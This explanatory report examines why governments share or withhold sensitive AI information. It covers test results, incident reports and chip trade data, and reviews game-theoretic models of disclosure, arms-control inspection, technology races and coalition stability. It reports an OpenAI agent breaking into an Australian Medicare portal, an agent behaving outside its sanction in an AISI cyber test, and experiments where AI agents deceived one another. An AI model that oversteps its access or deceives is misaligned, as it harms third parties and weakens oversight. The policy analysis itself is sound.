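# Why states share sensitive information about AI, and how sharing coalitions grow

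## What states might share about AI, and why they hesitate

Governments learn things about artificial intelligence (AI) that other governments would like to know. Their specialists test advanced models, some before release. Companies tell them when a model has misbehaved, and exporters apply to them for licences to ship the chips that models run on. Much of this is *sensitive information*, meaning information whose spread could harm the state or firm that supplied it. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of advanced AI alone. A government that agrees may still prefer to keep a particular test result to itself.

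A government may learn that a model developed on its soil has broken into a computer system abroad. It can tell the victim, who could then fix the weakness and look for damage. It can also tell a few allies, whose systems may have the same weakness, or warn the whole world. Or it can fix the problem at home and keep quiet. The more widely it shares the warning, the more people it protects, but the more people can work out what the model can do, how the government found out and who was at fault. In a similar case in 2026, a company rather than a government told the victim. An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, in June, and OpenAI e-mailed the responsible agency on 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

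The risk a government takes by sharing information about AI depends a good deal on the kind of information. Different parties hold data on capabilities, incidents, and trade and supply, and sharing each kind carries different risks.

### Capabilities

A model's developer and the government bodies it gives access to hold the information about what the model can do. An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI models, though some now use other names. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested more than 30 models in its first two years and shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had run more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and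 xAI. Some of these evaluations covered unreleased models, and companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

A shared result could give a government without such access time to, say, repair its networks before a model that is good at hacking goes on sale. In late 2026, for example, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told CAISI and the US National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to an Axios report relayed in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of a discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, then told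 journalists that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use, but would not name the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

A state that shares sensitive information risks losing its advantage. Constantin writes that American intelligence officials feared China could steal the encryption work and use it. A rival can also benefit without stealing a model. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that leaked test results can steer competitors toward research they would not have thought promising. Testers also need special methods to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and those methods would be just as useful to a malicious user.

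Sharing can also reduce the information a government receives. Much of what the institutes know comes from companies that cooperate voluntarily and attach conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of sharing test results with authorities in some dangerous cases, subject to confidentiality and to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information", and gives that commitment half marks because its wording is so loose. If an institute passed such results to a foreign government against the company's wishes, the company could send less next time. The sharing state and everyone it shares with would then know less.

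Forecasts reveal less than test results, at least when they are general. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that advanced models would transform cyber attack and defence within months, the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *Inteligența artificială ar putea compromite sisteme guvernamentale și private în câteva luni*. Readers of the warning learn that the five agencies are worried, but little about any particular model.

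### Incidents and near misses

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or escaped the limits set for it. A *near miss* could have become an incident but did no harm. Companies usually know first, and a government can share only what it has been told or has found out itself. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report an AI agent that breaks out. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from 2027. But these laws define such incidents so narrowly that no breakout had clearly qualified by the end of November 2026. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, though it is debatable whether a hack that injures nobody counts as one. Sometimes a government finds out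 first. AISI, for example, has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its own cyber tests.

The victim of an AI security failure has the most to gain from hearing about it, followed by anyone who runs the same model or the same vulnerable software. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how a failure that one organisation discovers often stays unknown to others until it happens to them. It also notes that reports lose value quickly, because a weakness found today may be irrelevant within months. The paper covers sharing among companies and with government, so it offers no direct evidence about sharing between states, but the same reasoning should hold for two national institutes that test similar models.

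An incident report can expose a weakness that someone else has not yet fixed. OpenAI puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track" for publication, apparently for this reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. This is a good reason to delay a public notice, but not to delay privately telling the victim, who is best placed to fix the weakness.

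States also hesitate because they fear blame, which they can't avoid by sharing privately. OpenAI disclosed the Australian breach itself and still drew public anger, both for the breach and for the delay. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). But a government that discloses a problem is certain to receive some blame, whereas by staying silent it risks more blame only if the story comes out. The temptation to stay silent is probably stronger for near misses, because there are no victims to discover them.

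### Trade and supply data

No single government is likely to know in full where chips go, who ends up using them, and how much of a scarce input a country has stockpiled. A chip maker knows its orders, a licensing office sees the buyer named on the form, and customs officers in a transit country see a crate. Perhaps only the authorities in the country where the chips finally run can find out who uses them. A shipment licensed for one country and quietly re-exported to another may look proper at each border until someone compares the two countries' records.

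Bargaining over information about shipments differs from bargaining over information about capabilities, because each partner may hold a piece that the others lack. By contrast, one or two countries hold most test results on the strongest American models, and their partners have little of the same kind to offer in return. A state that enforces export rules needs a transit country's records as much as the transit country needs that state's warnings. States that depend on imported inputs would also gain from early news of a shortage.

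Each kind of information is risky to share. A list of end users is also a list of some firm's customers, which the firm may have handed over in confidence. A hostile supplier can use a figure for stocks to work out how long it would have to withhold deliveries before factories stopped. And a government that explains how it knows about a smuggled shipment may expose its *sources and methods*, meaning the people, devices and techniques it used to obtain the intelligence. Governments have begun to cooperate despite these risks. In November 2026 the United States and a group of partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relays the *Financial Times*.

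### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr made the most explicit attempt to sort such information by whether a state should share it. Thurnherr considered only what the British and American institutes should share with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members had promised to share findings "as appropriate". Both institutes had better access to leading companies than the other members. Thurnherr saw three benefits to them from sharing. Common standards would give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules, openness would earn trust, and better-informed partners could take on part of the work.

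If information would be useful to share, its tier depends on whether it includes potentially sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or raise national security risks. If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share it by default. If the answer to either is clearly yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide all other cases individually.

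Evaluation standards and definitions of an AI incident fall in the default tier. Detailed evaluation methods and capability forecasts fall in the case-by-case tier. Test results on a model that is not yet on the market, and detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies, are for trusted allies only. The test results move to the case-by-case tier once the company releases the model. Thurnherr also allows that the institutes could share a less detailed version of an incident report more widely.

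Everything in the default tier concerns method or organisation, such as standards, testing software and lessons on how to build an institute. It includes no facts about particular models or accidents, so the material that is safest to share is the least useful to a government facing an emergency.

An attacker would learn something from a full technical account of how the model broke into the foreign system, so that account should be shared with trusted allies at most. A bare notice that a model entered a certain system on a certain date would probably pass both tests, because it reveals little that is proprietary or dangerous. But neither test covers blame, which may be what holds the government back. The scheme also leaves out trade and supply data.

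Thurnherr rated each category by judgement, without counting past leaks or companies that stopped cooperating, and calls the framework provisional. If the institutes gained the power to compel companies to hand over information, offending a company would matter less and some items might change tier. Later practice looks broadly consistent with the framework. The encryption discovery went to a close ally through classified channels. When Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026, they agreed to share information on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In the fuller text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Great Britain*, they chose "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Close intelligence partners would probably have done the same without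 any framework, so these cases support it only mildly.

### Some terms

The encryption warning also illustrates the *disclosure dilemma*, in which a state wants others to act on what it knows, but revealing it would expose how the state found out or what it can do. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, but did not describe the discoveries behind the advice, so operators had to take the urgency on trust. More detail would have made the warning more persuasive, but it would also have helped attackers. Political scientists have used data on nuclear intelligence to test whether an international body that can keep secrets eases this problem.

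When several states pool what they know, some may *free ride*, which means benefiting from what others supply without contributing, as when a member reads every incident report and files none. A pool of reports that only members can open is a *club good*, a benefit that members share and can keep from outsiders. Members can use this power of exclusion to discourage free riding, and Gekker and colleagues suggest doing so through membership fees or a rule that ties access to reporting. Most clubs still produce some *spillover*, the part of a coalition's benefit that outsiders receive without joining. For example, if members use the reports to repair widely sold software, everybody who installs the update is safer.

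Spillovers benefit the world but give states less reason to join a sharing club. In a hypothetical club, each member's reports are worth 1 to every other member, and a new member loses 4 in staff time and risk of leaks. A state that joins $n$ existing members gains $n - 4$, so it benefits only if the club already has more than four members. This threshold is the club's *critical mass*. If half the benefit spills over to outsiders, a state gets $0.5n$ without joining. Joining then adds only $0.5n - 4$, so the critical mass rises to eight.

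All of this assumes that states' reports are true and complete. Checking this is called *verification*, and completeness is harder to check than truth. Investigators can compare a reported break-in with the victim's records, but when a state reports no incidents, they have nothing to compare. There may have been no incidents, officials may have hidden something, or nobody may have looked. Officials can also be honestly unaware of an incident. Information Age dates OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare breach to almost two months after the event, following a review of billions of past runs, and the Australian authorities had not noticed the breach either.

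### What evidence exists

Several kinds of evidence bear on when states share information. Formal models predict what a self-interested government would do under stated assumptions, and laboratory experiments show what people do in a simplified version of the same choice. Statistical studies compare governments that reported with governments that did not. Histories of older information-sharing systems cover decades of real institutions, though in fields other than AI. Technical trials test whether tools for confidential sharing and for checking reports work.

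The only direct evidence comes from the AI arrangements that governments have begun since 2024, which are still limited. Attempts to measure these arrangements mostly record whether a channel exists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, has indicators for the exchange of risk information across borders that cover membership of emergency networks, signed agreements that mention AI, joint notices and joint exercises. A country could satisfy all of them without ever sharing information that might hurt it.

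## Models of the decision to disclose

A government deciding whether to share a sensitive report has to guess what it will get in return. In the simplest model, two states each have a report on how an AI system went wrong. Each state values the other's report at 4, for example because it can then repair its own systems. Each loses 3 by sharing its own report, through leaks, blame or an offended company. The table gives one state's payoff.

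| | The other state shares | The other state withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **This state shares** | 1 | −3 |
| **This state withholds** | 4 | 0 |

Withholding is better by 3 in either column, so in a single round neither state shares. Each ends up with 0, when each would have had 1 if both had shared. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The answer can change if the states face this choice repeatedly. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one. It is low if the government is impatient or expects the arrangement to collapse soon. Suppose each state shares for as long as the other does, and stops for good after the first refusal. A state that always shares gets $1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\delta)$. A state that withholds gets 4 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing therefore continues if $1/(1-\delta) \ge 4$,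 which means $\delta \ge 3/4$. In general, $\delta$ must be at least what a state loses by sending a report divided by what it gains by receiving one.

Confidentiality reduces the loss from sharing. If a secure channel cuts that loss from 3 to 1, mutual sharing yields 3 a round, and the condition becomes $3/(1-\delta) \ge 4$, or $\delta \ge 1/4$. Even a rather short-sighted government could keep up that exchange. Removing details to protect a source helps less, because it usually makes the report less useful too. If sharing the edited report causes a loss of 1 but the report is worth only 2, the threshold is 1/2.

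Exchanging more often also helps. A state that gives next year a weight of 0.7 won't sustain a yearly exchange at the original cost, but it gives the next quarter a weight of about 0.91, which is more than enough to sustain a quarterly one. This assumes that both states have something to report each quarter, but incidents occur irregularly.

These results assume that a state always notices when its partner withholds. If it notices only with probability $q$, the threshold at the original cost rises to $3/(3+q)$, which is 6/7, or about 0.86, when $q = 1/2$. With the same $q$ and a cost of 1, the threshold is only 0.4, so sharing can withstand poorer verification when confidentiality lowers the cost.

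Patience doesn't help a state whose partner has too little to offer. A state that loses 3 by reporting and receives something worth 2 is worse off in every round. The American and British institutes are roughly in this position with the rest of their network, so they would need one of the other returns that Thurnherr had in mind. The calculation shows when an exchange can last, but even above the threshold an exchange may never start, because two states that each expect the other to refuse will both refuse.

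### When silence counts as bad news

The two-state game leaves out what outsiders infer from silence. Suppose a state's control over its AI models deserves a grade from 0 to 10, and outsiders think every grade equally likely. The state can prove its grade at no cost, can't fake it, and wants outsiders to think it is high. If all states kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average, 5, so every state above 5 would publish. Outsiders would then know that the silent states were below 5 and assume 2.5, so every state above 2.5 would publish too. This repeats until every state with a grade above 0 has a reason to publish.

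Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applied it to a salesman whose customers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable to his product. Sanford Grossman reached the result independently in the same year. If the result held for governments, giving them an easy way to prove what they say would eventually be enough to get them to disclose.

But disclosure has drawbacks for governments. Suppose that in the example, publishing a grade reduces a state's payoff by $c$, measured in the same units as the grade. A state at the margin compares its grade minus $c$ with the average of the silent states below it, which is half its grade, so only states with grades above $2c$ publish. If $c$ is 3, every state below 6 stays silent, and outsiders can no longer tell a 1 from a 5. If $c$ is 1, only states below 2 stay silent. Confidentiality helps less here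 than in the exchange game, because a state can't impress the whole world through a secret channel.

Outsiders may also be unsure whether the state knows its own grade. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists this among the known reasons why unravelling fails, and traces it to work by Ronald Dye in 1985. If outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a state hasn't checked its grade, then even with free disclosure, every state below about 4.1 can stay silent and pass for one that doesn't know. This gives governments a reason not to look for AI incidents.

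A third assumption is that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, argue that a sender who is unsure of its audience's preferences may do best to say nothing. A test result showing that a country's newest model is excellent at hacking could impress an ally and frighten a neighbour. They also mention research which found that restaurants with the very highest hygiene ratings did not display them, although simple unravelling predicts that they would be the first to do so. Somewhat lower-rated restaurants did display theirs, to stand out from the worst.

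Sometimes the sender would prefer that the receiver learn nothing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) covers cases in which the receiver, once informed, would impose the harshest terms the sender could accept. In some equilibria, being able to prove the facts can leave the sender worse off than having no proof to offer. A country that depends on imported chip materials is in something like this position when it deals with its supplier. If the country has no credible way to show its stocks, the supplier can infer little from its silence, but if it has an audited inventory and refuses to share it, the supplier may suspect that the stocks have run out.

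### Lenders and rival firms

Businesses pool sensitive information too, and economists have modelled why. *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models lenders who know their own borrowers but not newcomers. When someone moves to a new town, the bank there can't tell whether that person is a safe or risky borrower, but the bank in the old town can. If the new bank charges all newcomers one rate, the safe borrowers pay for the defaults of the risky ones, and some of them stop borrowing. Banks that pool their files can set a rate for each borrower.

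In Pagano and Jappelli's model, lenders gain more from pooling their files on borrowers when borrowers move often and differ a lot from each other, when the credit market is large, and when information technology is good. They gain less when they fear that new competitors will use the files to win over their best customers. Pagano and Jappelli compared countries and found some support for the model. Lenders shared widely in Japan, Britain and the United States, where households moved often and consumer credit was well developed, and very little in Belgium and Italy. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause. Experimenters have since tested the model in a laboratory.

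For states, the closest parallel to a bank's borrower is a chip buyer. A smuggler who is refused a licence in one country can apply in another, much as a bad borrower can change banks, and a licensing office with no record of the buyer will want the first country's file. Sharing these files should become more attractive as buyers and shipments cross more borders. The banking model fits incidents less well, because a bank that reports a default exposes its customer, whereas a government that reports an incident may expose itself or its own industry. It fits somewhat better when a faulty AI model comes from a foreign company and runs in both countries. When it comes to sharing test results, a country with a large lead in AI resembles a bank that fears new competitors.

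In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) modelled information much closer to an AI incident report. Two competing firms choose how much to invest in computer security and how much of their security information to reveal, then set prices. By sharing, a firm risks a leak that would drive customers away, while its rival gets cheaper security and more trusting customers, so it's not obvious why a selfish firm would share at all.

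It does so because of prices. A rival whose demand has grown can afford to charge more, and once it does, the firm that shared can charge more as well. When the two firms are alike, each shares up to the point where

$$2b_1 L = b_2(dt + R).$$

Here $L$ is how much a little more sharing reduces the firm's own demand through leaks. The terms in brackets are how much it raises the rival's demand. Of these, $dt$ is the reassurance customers get from the shared information, which grows with the firm's security investment $t$, and $R$ comes from customers who switch. The coefficient $b_1$ measures how strongly a firm's sales respond to its own price, and $b_2$ how strongly they respond to its rival's. If $b_2$ is zero, the firms don't really compete, the right-hand side is zero and neither firm shares anything, whereas closer competition leads them to share more.

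That surprising result is probably the one least likely to carry over to states. Two governments in a military rivalry have no prices to raise together, and a government is unlikely to feel safer because its rival has become more comfortable. The mechanism might work between countries whose AI companies sell to the same nervous customers, since an accident at one company could put buyers off all of them. In the model, both firms share nothing if the effect on the rival's customers is harmful ($d$ below zero).

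The costs in the model are easier to recognise. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a security reporting centre funded by the US government, of passing the company's reports on software weaknesses to third parties, and broke off relations. An AI company might break off relations with an institute for the same reason. Gal-Or and Ghose also find that firms left to themselves share less than would be best for society, because no firm counts the full benefit to others. Governments have the same reason to share too little, since each answers to its own public.

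They also find that, under the main assumptions, a firm shares more when it sees its competitor share more. A firm that moves first knows this, so it commits to sharing more than it would if both chose at once, and both earn higher profits. But if the shared information mainly lowers the rival's cost of producing each unit, the rival can undercut on price, and more sharing by one firm can lead to less by the other. In an earlier model by Lawrence Gordon and colleagues, which focused on the costs of breaches, firms also had reasons to free ride on each other's security work. So an institute that publishes first may encourage others to share or may just save them the work, depending on what they do with the information. When there are many possible followers, the number already sharing also matters.

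### Inspections that expose the inspected

States that mistrust each other want proof that the other is keeping an agreement, and getting it may require inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom agree to limit weapons when doing so would save both of them money. They argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough, because a state can remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors. An explanation must also show why the state refuses to do so.

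In their model one state could arm and the other could monitor it. A deal saves both sides the costs of arming and conflict, and the monitoring state can use those savings to reward compliance. Let $S$ be the savings, $\lambda$ the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, $\tau$ the chance that monitors detect it, $k$ its cost and $G$ the gain from succeeding. The state that could arm will keep to the deal if

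$$\delta[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge \delta\lambda G - k.$$

The left side is what a state that cheats expects to lose. It loses the reward if it succeeds, because new weapons are visible, or if monitors catch it first. The right side is what it expects to gain. A larger or quicker gain requires better detection. This sets a minimum level of openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

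Too much openness can also make a deal fail. Inspectors who look for banned weapons may learn where a base is weak or how good the permitted weapons are. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would do better to use what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than to keep the deal. Suppose reassurance takes inspections that catch 60% of violations, but inspections that catch more than 40% reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. Then no deal can work. If inspections revealed only violations, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

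They test the idea on three sets of negotiations. The most striking case is Iraq in the 1990s. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections, particularly at the palaces of its president, Saddam Hussein, and at the office that hid weapons work and also protected him. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and its Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had placed people in inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, reasoning as Milgrom's customers do. They were wrong, because Iraq had another reason to keep inspectors out, which was to protect Saddam.

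Some scholars argue that no inspection could have proved the absence of weapons in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman reply that American-led investigators did so at modest cost after the 2003 invasion. Proof was therefore technically possible, but those investigators had the backing of an occupying army, and Saddam's regime no longer existed to be put at risk. Their success is weaker evidence of what Saddam could have accepted while in power.

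Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but did not agree to limit air and land forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". It was worried about France as well as its enemies, since France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. Sharing information with allies can also harm a state if it reveals the state's weakness.

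The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows one way to verify compliance while protecting secrets. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The negotiators settled on more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

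The rivalries in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but Coe and Vaynman chose the cases rather than sampling from all negotiations. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds domestic politics to the explanation, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge with light monitoring, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive inspection.

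Under this theory, limits on AI look hard to agree on. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive where a capability is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian products, and they consider cyber weapons harder to limit than warships. Checking what a rival's model can do might mean entering a data centre that holds valuable trade secrets and perhaps military work. Exchanging incident reports requires much less access, as long as neither side needs proof that the other has reported everything. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party, better sensors or a more open society could ease the problem. A third party helps only if both sides believe it will keep their secrets, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections gave states a reason to doubt that.

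### What rivals do when they know each other's strength

In a race to build a powerful technology, the information disclosed can itself make everyone less safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and picks a level of safety $s$ from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a loser gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. When $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad for the loser as a disaster.

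They compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or each team knows every team's. The formulas give these chances of disaster when there are two teams.

| Enmity $e$ | Maximum capability $\mu$ | No team knows | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

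Complete ignorance is safest throughout, but it's also the least realistic case, since a state usually has some idea of its own resources. Comparing the last two columns is more useful, and which of them is safer depends on enmity and on $\mu$. When $\mu$ is low, a team can make up for most differences in capability by cutting corners.

When capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams. If the leader is too careful, the second team can skimp on safety and overtake it. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level to about $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead and $e$ is the enmity between teams. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70% chance of disaster, so publicity is dangerous when the race is close. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skimp on safety, but they win only if all the others are weak too. Secrecy is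 therefore dangerous when every team may be weak, and it tends to be safer than publicity when teams are more capable or enmity is greater.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object to the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck. In their version, a state with performance $k_i$ beats one with $k_j$ with probability

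$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}},$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. With $m = 1$, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning. With $m = 20$ it gives 98%, and as $m$ grows without limit the model approaches the earlier one.

States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but they cut back drastically on safety when they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. They recall that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to promote the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, which suggests that better information might have slowed the leader in that race.

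The two models thus disagree largely because they differ on how much luck affects the outcome of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works. Both descriptions fit parts of AI. Training a larger version of a familiar model looks like iteration, and if most progress came that way, publishing proof that two rivals were level would be risky. If most progress depended on unforeseen ideas, that would favour openness.

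Hostility also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same model implies that a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low. Telling a very hostile rival that it is far behind may therefore not make it more cautious. The leader may not become more cautious either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models countries that either pause or accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. In that model, confidence might encourage a frontrunner to race, whereas uncertainty about the technology can leave neither side sure of victory.

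The models in Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. fix in advance who knows what, so they show what would happen if capabilities became known, but not whether a state would reveal them. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), firms choose whether to announce that they have solved the first stage of a problem, and rivals learn from the announcement only if the success comes soon after the race begins. In other work cited there, firms disclose for reasons such as showing strength or scaring cautious competitors out of the race. A government that announces an impressive test result may have similar aims.

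A rival might want to know about conduct as well as capability. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high enough risk of a common disaster would stop if, and only if, their rivals stopped. When they can't observe this reliably, the race turns into a war of attrition, in which each waits for the others to give up. Timely evidence of whether the others have stopped would help them. A state could in principle provide this evidence without revealing how good its best model is, although checking it may run into the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

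### Disclosure on conditions

In most of these models, a state fears that the other side will misuse the information it shares. It could avoid this if it could reveal the information only to a partner already bound to respond in an agreed way. DiGiovanni and Clifton work out how much this *conditional disclosure* could achieve.

In their example, two countries are on the brink of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division but does not know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it won't attack unless it knows where the weak point is. A strong Country 2 could prove its strength and prevent the war by admitting inspectors, but they would also find the weak point, so it keeps them out. If Country 1 thinks Country 2 is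 unlikely enough to be strong, it offers too little territory and they fight.

Each country could instead hand its decisions to a device that can read the other's device before acting. Country 2's device would admit the inspectors only if Country 1's device were committed to offering a division that reflects what they find and to not exploiting the weak point. Otherwise, it would reveal nothing and punish Country 1.

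The theorem applies to any number of players. It covers every possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect if the others jointly punished it while keeping their secrets from it. For each such outcome, some set of devices makes it an equilibrium, so no player gains by switching to another device. These outcomes include all the efficient ones that meet this condition, meaning those that can't be improved for one player without hurting another. In earlier models of this type, players could not verify each other's information, so an agreement also had to leave no one with a reason to lie. That restriction is unnecessary here because the devices disclose either the truth or nothing.

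Two devices that each wait for the other to cooperate may wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with computer programs that simulate each other but, with a small probability $\epsilon$, cooperate without checking. Cooperating without checking ends the loop, but a cheat can exploit it. The cheat can gain at most $(1-\epsilon)^{-2} - 1$ times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff when $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

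The theorem assumes that each side can see what the other is committed to do, and that neither can change its mind after reading the other's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that today's human institutions and AI systems cannot make such commitments, and they offer the result as an ideal standard. A government can sign a treaty promising not to exploit what it learns about the other side's weak point, but it will still know the weak point, and its successor can break the treaty.

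The devices also have to be understandable to others without revealing everything. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that players may find it impractical to reveal their strategies or source code. For a state, a full account of when it would share and when it would retaliate is itself sensitive information. Experiments with AI agents that can read each other's programs have so far produced both cooperation and deception, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

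DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies would inspect each other and report only what both sides had agreed to release. If a copy tried to send out anything more, the box would erase its contents. Cryptographic tools can already do parts of this for human institutions, such as comparing two confidential lists and revealing only the matches, but they can't detect whether a state left entries off its list.

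## Models of how a small coalition grows

The models of disclosure mostly concern two parties. Once a few states share information, another state has to decide whether to join, and the members have to decide whether to admit it. Economists first studied this kind of choice among companies that fix prices, and later among countries that cut pollution. They usually find that coalitions stay small.

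A *stable coalition* is a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The formal version comes from d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*. In their model, $k$ of the firms in an industry form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price, while the other firms sell as much as they like at that price. If each member earns $M(k)$ and each outsider earns $O(k)$, the cartel is stable when

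$$M(k) \ge O(k-1) \quad\text{and}\quad M(k+1) \le O(k).$$

The first condition rules out departures, since a firm that leaves becomes an outsider to a cartel of $k-1$ firms. The second rules out new members.

Outsiders earn more than members here, because they benefit from the high price without cutting output. d'Aspremont and colleagues quote the economist George Stigler, who wrote that the promoter of a merger can expect from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". A cartel can still be stable, because the price falls when a member leaves, and the member gains only if outsiders earn more at that lower price than it earned inside the cartel. With a finite number of identical firms, some cartel is always stable, and one can find it by starting with a single firm and adding others until the next would gain nothing by joining. The stable cartel may be very small.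 In their worked example, it has three firms whether the industry has four or four hundred.

### Why treaties attract few members

No court can force a country to join a treaty, so the treaty itself has to make membership worthwhile. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied the stability test to environmental treaties and found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives a version of the analysis simple enough to work by hand.

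Each of $N$ identical countries chooses how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut is worth $w$ to every country, whoever cuts it, and a country that cuts $x$ units pays $ax^2/2$. A country acting alone cuts until the last unit costs it $w$, at $x = w/a$. If $k$ countries sign a treaty and count each other's benefits, each cuts $k$ times as much as it would alone. The table shows the payoffs for ten countries with $w = 10$ and $a = 0.25$.

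| Signatories | Each signatory | Each outsider | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

With two signatories, a third country gets 4,600 whether or not it joins, and Barrett assumes it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 if it joined and 6,200 if it didn't, so it stays out. The treaty ends up with three members and about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

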